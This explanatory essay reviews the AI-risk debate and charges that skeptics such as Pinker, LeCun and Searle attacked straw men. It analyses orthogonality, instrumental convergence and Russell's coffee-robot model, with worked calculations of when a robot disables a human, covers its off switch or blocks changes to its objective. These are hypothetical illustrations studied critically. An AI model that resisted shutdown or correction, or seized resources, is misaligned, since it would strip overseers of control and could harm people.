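# AI-risk advocates' charges that skeptics attack straw men

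## Before 2014: the argument for AI risk and what counts as a straw man

For more than two decades, some researchers and philosophers, here called AI-risk advocates, have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Skeptics answer that the risk is negligible, incoherent or a distraction from more pressing matters. Advocates have long accused skeptics of attacking a straw man, which means refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view instead of the real one.

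The distorted version usually comes from films. In the *Terminator* series, a military computer network becomes self-aware, decides to exterminate humanity and sends armed robots after the survivors. The "Terminator version" of AI risk is the claim that real machines will become conscious, hate people or crave power, and attack with robots. Advocates say they fear something closer to an industrial accident. Someone builds a very capable machine and gives it a goal that leaves out something people need. The machine pursues the goal anyway and harms people because they are in the way.

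### The argument in four steps

Three texts held most of the case before 2014. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) on his website and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. The same year Oxford University Press brought out *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a chapter on AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had circulated in draft. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then gave the two most general premises their standard wording. None of the three wrote the argument out in quite this form, but together they supply four steps:

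1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a final goal being what an agent pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Very different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This is instrumental convergence.
3. Human values are very hard to state completely, so the goal that people give a machine may well leave out something they care about.
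4. An AI far more capable than people could pursue its goal in spite of them.

If all four hold, a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take what people need and to resist correction, and people could not stop it. The argument contains no date. The Singularity Institute's successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it did not forecast any particular time for such AI.

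By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, compute the decimals of pi, or make paperclips. Bostrom answers the objection that a really intelligent being would see how pointless this is with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. In the same way, even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent, a machine could excel at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

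The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom makes a claim about which agents are logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing would not necessarily be easy. A later paper, with an abstract on the forum LessWrong under the heading *Arguing orthogonality published form*, makes the more practical claim that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviewing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". His doubt is not a straw man, because it concerns something advocates believe.

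The clearest illustration of instrumental convergence is the chess-playing robot Omohundro described in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so it rates any action that lets someone unplug it very low and chooses something else. It acquires matter and energy because they help with chess, as they do with almost any goal, and it has no built-in concern for whoever loses them. It guards its goal against change because a future version of itself with a different goal might give up chess. The robot needs no programmed fear of death to protect itself, because survival is an instrumental goal, one it pursues only as a means to playing chess.

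Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may sometimes resist, and he pointed out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. He argued that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources, with some exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by trying to seize resources.

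Values are hard to state correctly even in chess. Suppose a chess robot counts its wins in an internal register, and its designer defines the goal as maximizing that number. The best strategy is then to increase the number directly and never play. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal by what one wants to happen in the world, which is manageable for chess but much harder for human welfare. Yudkowsky divided failures at the harder task into technical ones, where the code does not do what its author thinks it does, and philosophical ones, where the author set out to build the wrong thing and even success would help nobody. His example of technical failure was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it above all. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling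 faces would also accept a tiny drawing of a smile, and whether a superintelligence built on that network would fill the galaxy with such drawings.

That last image assumes an enormously capable machine, and so does the argument as a whole. Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a professor with a high IQ, who is no match for a man with a gun. He meant the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is what allowed humans to invent guns. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, showed how much the argument depends on the machine's capability. An AI that might beat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has to compare fighting with cooperating. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *W* and *L* the values it places on victory and defeat, and *C* the value of cooperation. Fighting is the better choice only if *pW*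 + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*. Convergent drives alone do not determine whether this condition holds, and a modest *p* may well make cooperation the better choice.

The four steps don't require a machine to hate people, be conscious or have a body. The chess robot has no attitude to people. Bostrom even allows for a mind so alien that it has no clear counterpart to beliefs and desires, and software with an internet connection can already act on the world. An agent that gathers resources without limit would look, from outside, very much like one that craves power, and a skeptic who writes that advocates expect machines to seek power has described them correctly. But the skeptic is mistaken if he assumes that advocates expect machines to want power for its own sake, as an ambitious person might.

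Advocates sometimes made it easy to mistake their argument for a claim about malevolent robots. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that the chess robot would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

### Films as evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, reported that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response more than half the time was a remark about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought people treated the films as a kind of historical precedent, even though hardly anyone believed they were prophecy. It was as if the events had happened on another planet and the only question was whether they would happen again here.

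Yudkowsky's objection is partly about probability. A storyteller has to commit to one detailed course of events and cannot write "I don't know" into the plot. Yudkowsky measured the evidence needed to justify such a choice in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Singling out one scenario from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular one is true. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the first 98 of those 100 bits.

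Yudkowsky also argued that fiction can set the terms of debate. A conversation that begins with *The Matrix* turns into one about robot armies and which side will win. He remarked that anyone who wanted to corrupt the discussion could hardly do better than to make everyone start by refuting *Terminator*. This is an early form of the later straw-man complaint, though in 2007 he was criticizing a habit of mind rather than any particular critic.

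A person who fears AI because of a film makes the same error as one who dismisses the fear because it resembles a film. Yudkowsky caught himself making it. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not do much for intelligence, he answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realized that the man did not exist. In his chapter on global risk, he made a related criticism of his own side. Some people argue that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, without showing that it would have a motive to do so. He compared this to predicting a future full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them.

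### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Accusing a particular critic of misrepresentation is different from complaining that films distort a debate. Philosophers who study argument distinguish several kinds of misrepresentation, which are easiest to see in an example unrelated to AI.

Suppose some residents ask their council to cut the speed limit on the high street from 30 to 20 miles an hour, because a car that hits a child at 20 is less likely to kill her. A councillor replies that the residents want to rid the town of cars altogether, and that this would bankrupt the shops. This is a straw man, because he is arguing against a proposal the residents did not make.

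Suppose one resident has also written to the local paper to say that traffic noise has stopped her hens from laying. The councillor reads her letter aloud, word for word, has a vet refute it, and announces that the case for the lower limit has failed. He has quoted her accurately, but he has still cheated by treating the weakest argument on the other side as if it were the whole case. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified this as a separate form of the fallacy, the weak man. Fact-checking won't necessarily expose it, because a weak man may rest on a "scrupulously accurate" account of what someone argued, as Aikin and Casey (2014) observe in *Don't Feed The Trolls*.

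Finally, the councillor may say that some people think nobody should ever travel faster than a horse, without being able to name any of them. Aikin and Casey (2011), in *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men*, call this a hollow man, a view that nobody on the other side holds, attributed to unnamed opponents.

They add that each of the three has innocent uses. If half the town has read the letter about the hens, somebody should answer it, and the councillor does nothing wrong by doing so if he then addresses the child and the car. In the AI debate, the Terminator version is a straw man when attributed to Bostrom, but it is at worst a weak man when attributed to a frightened filmgoer who believes it, and correcting it may do some good.

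### Four questions for judging a charge

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask whenever an advocate, or a skeptic, complains of misrepresentation:

1. Whose view is the critic describing?
2. What did those people write?
3. Does anyone hold the version under attack?
4. Does the critic also answer the stronger version?

Readers can't check a claim that "alarmists" expect a robot uprising, so a critic first needs to name someone who does. Readers can then consult that person's writing, though it doesn't always settle the matter. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton notes that it can be hard to determine an arguer's real position, and he treats this as one of the main practical difficulties in proving a charge of straw man. People write loosely, and they change their minds. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) calls the opposite error the iron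 man, which means inappropriately rebuilding an argument in a stronger form than its author gave it. Advocates can do this to arguments from their own side. In 2008, Omohundro did use the word "sociopath", and he did say that the chess robot *will* resist being turned off unless people design it very carefully. It is fair for a critic to hold him to those words, even if Bostrom chose better ones in 2012.

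Whether anyone holds the version of the argument that a skeptic attacks is a question of fact, and the Terminator version did appear in publicity for at least one paper on AI risk. In 2014 a publisher advertised a paper by Omohundro with a press release on the newswire Cision, titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which likened the paper's subject to the plot of a *Terminator* film. A skeptic who mocked that release would have been responding to a comparison the publisher had actually made.

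Useful criticism addresses the stronger version of the argument, and some critics clearly did so. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), written for the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves its designers defined, so the program cannot pursue that goal by breaking into other computers. It then raises the obvious reply about programs with a wider search space. The objection is weaker than the critic supposed, because Omohundro had been talking about systems that act in the world, but it does address his actual argument. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several numbered statements he denied, Caplan (2016) answered them point by point. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and said that the rest of the statement on orthogonality had too much jargon for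 him to know whether he agreed. Some failures to address the real argument may start with the way advocates phrased it.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made an early charge of this kind against an advocate, protesting that Yudkowsky's chapter had misdescribed his proposal. Hibbard said he had used reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, but Yudkowsky had treated it as one specific algorithm, a neural network that classifies pictures. Hibbard seems right about the algorithm, though the worry about tiny smiles arguably applies to any system that learns to recognize happiness from a limited set of examples. Yudkowsky did well to name Hibbard and quote him at length, but he fell short in addressing the stronger version of the proposal. Hibbard had replaced the 2001 proposal with a revised one in 2004. Yudkowsky acknowledged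 this in a footnote pointing to Hibbard's critique and his own reply, but kept the older proposal in the text as his example of failure.

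## 2014 to 2018: Terminator headlines and Pinker's "alpha male" argument

The argument about AI risk reached a wide public in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned that AI might threaten humanity. In November, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), and invited other scientists and writers to comment. Lanier treated the fear of superintelligence as a religious idea expressed in technical terms. He asked his audience to imagine cheap little drones that kill people, and argued that it hardly matters whether terrorists or an AI direct them, since the drones do the harm. He named Musk and Hawking but not Bostrom. The editor's introduction mentioned Bostrom's book but let contributors choose their own topics, so they could dismiss fears of AI in general without answering any particular advocate.

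Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, wrote the comment that advocates have disputed ever since. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that this ability doesn't supply the goal. People who expect superhuman machines to depose their masters, he argued, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed the urges of history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and argued that nothing in intelligence itself would give a machine the same urges. Pinker found it telling that people who predicted disaster never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

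Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, repeated this and added a point about engineering. He expected roboticists to build in safeguards, as the makers of table saws and space heaters do, and thought that slow progress would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. He also considered a machine so good at one of its programmed goals, such as "commandeering energy", that it tramples on the others. This came very close to the advocates' argument but missed Omohundro's essential point that nobody has to program that goal, because a machine would seize energy as a means to almost any other goal.

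### Two replies to Pinker

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, had already pointed to that step in November 2014. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, he welcomed Pinker's agreement with the orthogonality thesis but said the worry was instrumental convergence. His example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* later repeated the point and answered Pinker's remark about AI developing along female lines by saying that nature is violent "not because it is male but because it is inhuman".

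Muehlhauser was right about the 2014 comment. Pinker asked why a superhuman robot would want to take over the world as if the question had no answer, but Bostrom answers it in his book. Muehlhauser's version of the answer was cruder than Bostrom's, though. He wrote that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have, and left out the exceptions Bostrom had listed in 2012.

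He also conceded that some contributors might be answering arguments they had heard from other people. The physicist Lee Smolin, for example, complained that advocates seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. MIRI did not argue that way, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil did, and he confidently expected human-level AI in about 15 years, so Smolin was attacking a weak man rather than a straw man.

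Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the same complaint about the whole discussion in a comment headed "Of Myths and Moonshine". He agreed that many arguments for AI risk had been unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. Many contributors, he wrote, seemed to be "responding to those arguments and ignoring the more substantial arguments" of Omohundro, Bostrom and others. This weak-man charge is fairly careful, because Russell admits that the bad arguments exist. But he does not name the people who made them or the contributors who responded only to them.

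Russell then restated the substantive argument in terms of optimization. When a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care very much about one of those.

A hypothetical program divides 10 units of resources between a factory's output, *x*, and clean air, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its designers score it only on output. Every unit spent on air reduces output by one unit, so the program chooses *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, without any hostility to clean air. If the designers require at least 4 units for air, the program chooses *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. But if a clean river also depends on the same 10 units and the designers leave it out of the program's instructions, the river gets 0.

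Russell wrote "often" because the result depends on a trade-off. If keeping the air clean did not lower the program's score, the program would have no reason to reduce air quality. A program like this is also not much of a threat by itself, since someone will smell the air and change the score. Russell therefore added the premise of instrumental convergence. One can doubt that premise on other grounds, but an observation about testosterone does not address it.

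### Evil machines and imminent machines

MIRI used Russell's passage against two other skeptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, whom it accused of matching Bostrom to the nearest "evil robot panic" stereotype. The charge fits Searle very well. In a review of *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers will not rise up and kill us because they aren't conscious and so can have no real malice. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious, and in a footnote that mentions Searle by name, he sets aside the question of whether machines have true intentions as irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle was therefore refuting a premise that the book doesn't contain. As an example of harm without malice, MIRI offered Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

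Brooks is a more mixed case. He wrongly described MIRI as an organization with "researchers worrying about evil AI". But he also thought general-purpose AI was probably centuries away, which gave him a real disagreement with advocates about how much to worry now.

In February 2016 Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote on Facebook that a machine could take over the world only if someone specifically designed it to be "malevolent and unstoppable". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he knew of nobody concerned about malevolent AI. On that point LeCun had attacked a straw man. But LeCun had also made an engineering argument. He compared a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, and said that only a series of stupid mistakes could produce one. Muehlhauser quoted this argument but did not respond to it.

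Another misreading was to treat a distant date for superintelligence as a lack of concern. Later in 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of them saw a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell, one of the best-known AI-risk advocates, had chosen that answer himself.

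Unlike Etzioni's survey, Bostrom's asked about danger, and more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. In his published response, Etzioni did not defend drawing conclusions about danger from predicted dates. He apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied.

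Editors liked using images from the Terminator films. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the outlet agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, because Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down.

The AI risk that advocates describe does resemble *The Terminator* in some ways. In the second film the computer network attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off, and Omohundro predicted that even a chess robot would resist being switched off. In both the film and the advocates' warnings, people lose control of a machine and it kills them. Advocates reject the film's explanation, in which the machine must first become conscious, but their more careful statements on this point are modest. Dafoe and Russell wrote only that the risk "need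 not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", and MIRI allowed that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as people do.

### *Enlightenment Now*

Pinker returned to the subject in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he traced the idea of a "Robopocalypse" to a muddled notion of intelligence and "a Nietzschean will to power". He said the people who fear it think of intelligence as a potion. They reason that humans have more of it than animals and have domesticated or exterminated them, so a future AI with more of it than humans will do the same to us. Pinker thought this made no more sense than worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off our cattle. He argued that an AI designed by engineers could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an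 old comic strip, who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker doesn't attribute this reasoning to anyone by name, but he quotes Musk, who called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking, who warned that it could "spell the end of the human race". Both remarks are about how bad the outcome might be, and neither mentions a will to power. Hawking had also written an article on superintelligent machines with Russell, so Pinker could easily have found the kind of argument behind the warning.

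Others had made the comparison with animals before him. In 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the alpha-male passage in an article, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, wrote a rebuttal, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Torres told readers never to project human psychology onto machines, and then compared humanity to a colony of ants on a building site. The builders kill the ants without hating them, because they are more powerful and want something else. MIRI had used invasive species to make a similar point.

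Such comparisons show that the stronger side can do terrible damage without malice, but not that a machine's goals would conflict with ours. Builders and invasive species take land and food because they evolved to need them, which is Pinker's point about natural selection. Advocates need instrumental convergence to explain why a machine that never evolved would compete with us too. Someone who had heard about the ants, but not about the chess robot or the digits of pi, could reasonably come away with something like Pinker's version. Still, advocates had published the argument for instrumental convergence ten years before his book, and Muehlhauser had addressed it to him by name.

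Pinker then wrote that once evil robots had come to seem "too kitschy to take seriously", the "existential guardians" had discovered the value alignment problem, the danger that a machine will carry out a badly chosen goal literally. A machine told to control the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and another might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He dismissed such stories as self-refuting.

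Pinker gets the chronology wrong, because advocates did not fall back on this argument when robots went out of fashion. The smiling faces come from the chapter Yudkowsky circulated in 2006, and Russell had already invoked the genie and King Midas in his Edge comment. But Pinker had now described the argument and given reasons for rejecting it, so from 2018 on nobody could fairly accuse him of answering only the Terminator version.

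In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson found a weakness in how these two replies fit together. He admired the book and thought other threats were much more imminent than AI. But he noticed that Pinker first separates intelligence from motivation, and later argues that a truly intelligent machine would balance conflicting goals and understand what people meant. If the first claim is right, why couldn't a machine apply enormous intelligence to a goal that looks insane to us, as people often have?

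Pinker addressed self-preservation, the other half of the advocates' case, in a debate with Russell that the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. An iPhone does not plan, so it is not the kind of system Omohundro described. The bee is a better example, but Bostrom could accept it, since he treats survival as only an instrumental goal. Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker who saw a will to dominance as the problem, and called that idea a straw man.

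### Torres, Pinker and the bridges

Torres wrote a long critique of the book's chapter on existential threats and accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men". One was the contrast between optimists and pessimists, since many of the people most worried about AI also hope for a technological utopia. Torres (2019) then made the case in the *Salon* article *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*. The Swedish writer Olle Häggström, who loved Pinker's early books, recommended Torres's article to his readers. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) complained of "unacceptably bad scholarship".

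Most damagingly, Pinker had listed Russell among the AI experts who were "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. When Torres asked Russell about this, he replied that it was "an incorrect characterization".

Pinker defended himself in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He pointed out that the article by Russell he had relied on also gives reasons for optimism and describes five ways in which people will manage the risks. This does not justify Pinker's list, because someone can expect people to manage the risks and still consider them serious.

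Pinker's use of another remark by Russell is harder to judge. Russell had once said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Pinker quoted this in the book to support his view that safety is an ordinary part of engineering, and repeated it to Russell in their 2020 debate. He quoted Russell accurately, but Russell's comment on Edge suggests that he meant the remark as advice. Russell wrote there that the field needed to change its goals, and that there was cause for optimism if researchers came to treat alignment as an intrinsic part of AI. Pinker treats that condition as already met. In the debate, Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, as he believed he was doing.

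In the letter, Pinker also makes a counter-charge, accusing Russell and others of a "two-step" in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards. Many warnings do proceed in that order, including a fire inspector's, but there is nothing underhand about it. Pinker and Russell disagree about whether the safeguards are obvious. Pinker thinks any competent engineer would supply them, while Russell thinks nobody yet knows how.

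Pinker had a better complaint about *Salon*. Torres told its readers that Pinker "seriously misunderstands" the case for AI risk, mocked the word "Robopocalypse" and printed an attack on the alpha-male line, but never mentioned that the same chapter discusses value alignment. Torres could hardly have missed this, because the *Salon* article opens by citing Pinker's essay *Enlightenment Wars*, which says he had argued against both the possibility that AI would subjugate us and the possibility that it would wipe us out by accident as "collateral damage".

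Torres also quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted Pinker to explain what would stop an advanced AI from "being explicitly programmed to cause maximum damage". So at least one advocate worried about a machine built to do harm, though Muehlhauser had told LeCun three years earlier that he knew of nobody who did.

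## 2019: Russell's Human Compatible and the exchange with LeCun

Russell made his fullest reply to skeptics in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published in October 2019. He traces the danger of an incomplete goal to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build a machine to optimize a fixed objective that they supply. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters, he examines the reasons skeptics give for not worrying.

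Russell quotes Pinker's line about alpha-male psychology and LeCun's remark that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct, jealousy or other destructive "emotions" unless people build them in. His answer to both is that it makes no difference whether people build them in, because staying switched on becomes a subgoal of whatever objective a machine has. He makes the same argument against simply switching off a dangerous machine, since a superintelligent one would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it.

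Russell represents Pinker and LeCun fairly, since both argued that dangerous motives have to be put into a machine. But his wording is careless. He first puts "emotions" in quotation marks, then drops the marks and writes that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway, as subgoals", even though his argument depends on the difference between emotions and subgoals. He also answers the easier of LeCun's arguments. In the article, he leaves out LeCun's 2016 comparison of a dangerous AI to a car without brakes, although he replies to Pinker's similar point about the culture of safety.

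Russell's list of arguments that "hardly merit refutation" raises a different problem, because he attributes them to "some well-known AI researchers" without naming any. The list includes the arguments that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have, and that intelligence cannot be infinite. Russell says he has read or heard dozens like them. If he had stopped there, this would be a weak man, and readers have only his word that it isn't a hollow man, an argument nobody made. But he goes on to quote and answer Etzioni, Brooks and several others by name, so the list is more of a jab than the substance of his case.

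Russell treats one named source worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a panel of AI researchers, includes the claim that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell presents this as the view that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, and suspects the panel of tribalism. But the sentence includes the word "probably", contrasts real machines with those in films, and doesn't mention human-level AI. Russell could reasonably object to such a loose remark, but he should not have made it stronger first.

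### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In late September 2019 LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, posted a link on the site to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue, as Pinker had, that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection and not from intelligence, and they point to orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone. They say that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They would rather people worried about weapons, lost jobs and failures in critical systems.

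They set out to refute the fear of "power-hungry robots deciding, of their own volition, to take over the world". Their examples are Skynet, the network in *The Terminator*, and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew to save itself. They don't name any AI-risk advocates. Evolution produces a survival instinct, but they don't consider that a machine might also protect itself in order to achieve some other goal.

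Many people do fear power-hungry robots, so LeCun and Zador did not invent the view. But the article attacks a weak man, because it rebuts that fear and then concludes that "we dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover", which also dismisses the advocates' stronger argument. LeCun had reason to know the difference, since Russell had criticized him on this point in *Vanity Fair* two years earlier.

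### The coffee robot

Under LeCun's post, a commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that advocates worry about power and survival as instrumental goals, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Several well-known researchers then joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves what they wrote.

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which actions lead to states with given probabilities and rewards. In it, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but it has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that, however small the risk, the best plan includes pressing the button, and that the robot would do so with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

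Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 0.01 probability of switching the robot off. Going straight for the coffee is then worth 0.99 on average. If the button that disables the human always works and pressing it carries no penalty, pressing it first raises the average to 1, so the robot does that.

Small changes reverse the result. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming someone, disabling the human is worth 1 − *c*, which is less than 0.99 whenever *c* is greater than 0.01. Discounting delayed rewards can have the same effect. If pressing the button takes an extra step, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor below 0.99, such as 0.98, the coffee is worth less than 0.99 by that route and the robot leaves the human alone.

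But the robot may also have a harmless way to protect itself, such as locking a cover over its off switch. With no discounting, its options look like this:

| Plan | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 0.05 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the human first | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cover the off switch first | 1 | 1 |

The penalty protects the human from injury but still gives the robot a reason to make itself impossible to stop. The designers can penalize covers too, but then they have to anticipate what the robot might try next. Impatience discourages any delay, including the time spent covering the switch, but only while the risk of being switched off is small. If *p* rises to 0.05, going straight for the coffee is worth 0.95, and covering the switch is again the better plan, even with a discount factor of 0.98.

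So Russell was right about the MDP he described, but he had claimed too much in *Vanity Fair*. He said there that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, which is close to the truth. He also said that if you threaten it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". Whether it would do so depends on what else its designers put into the objective and how much reward it would lose by killing you.

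### LeCun's five replies

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
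3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun's reply addresses instrumental convergence, a term he used himself, but some of it is weak. Russell's robot does its harm before it delivers the coffee, so becoming docile afterwards helps little, and many jobs, such as running a power grid, never end. LeCun gave no evidence that the specialized machine would *always* win. His case rests mainly on safeguards and the ability to correct them.

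The off-switch argument also applies to correcting a robot's objective. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human will rewrite the objective before the robot reaches the coffee. For a robot built only to achieve its present objective, the expected value is 0.99 if it allows the rewrite and 1 if it prevents it. LeCun pointed out that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which they cannot do with a person. This is an advantage as long as the machine can't stop them.

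Russell's remedy was to replace the fixed objective with uncertainty about what people want. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% chance to the coffee being worth 1 and a 1% chance to it being worth −1, perhaps because the drinker has a heart condition. It also expects the human to switch it off only in the bad case. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99, since the bad case then yields 0, while blocking the switch is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch alone, but only because it expects the human to know better than it does.

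LeCun also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. Russell had called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and added that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". He hadn't used the word "stupid", but LeCun had some reason to feel insulted. LeCun insisted that he fully understood instrumental convergence. He thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

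### What counts as optimal

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that kills people risks retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" that are at least as well armed, and that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

The first half of this is a good objection to generalizing quickly from the toy example to the real world. If attacking the human carries a 2% risk that somebody destroys the robot, the attack is worth 0.98 and the robot should risk being switched off instead. But Zador also argued against "killing all humans" and a "genocide strategy", whereas Russell's robot had disabled one person. The force field is the same option as the switch cover in the table, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he was trying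 to avoid.

Russell was less patient with the question about optimality, comparing it to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador answered that the killer robot was more like solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, a correct solution but not a natural one. Russell needed only one example to show that harm doesn't require a built-in motive to do harm, but that example couldn't settle Zador's question of how often such cases would arise.

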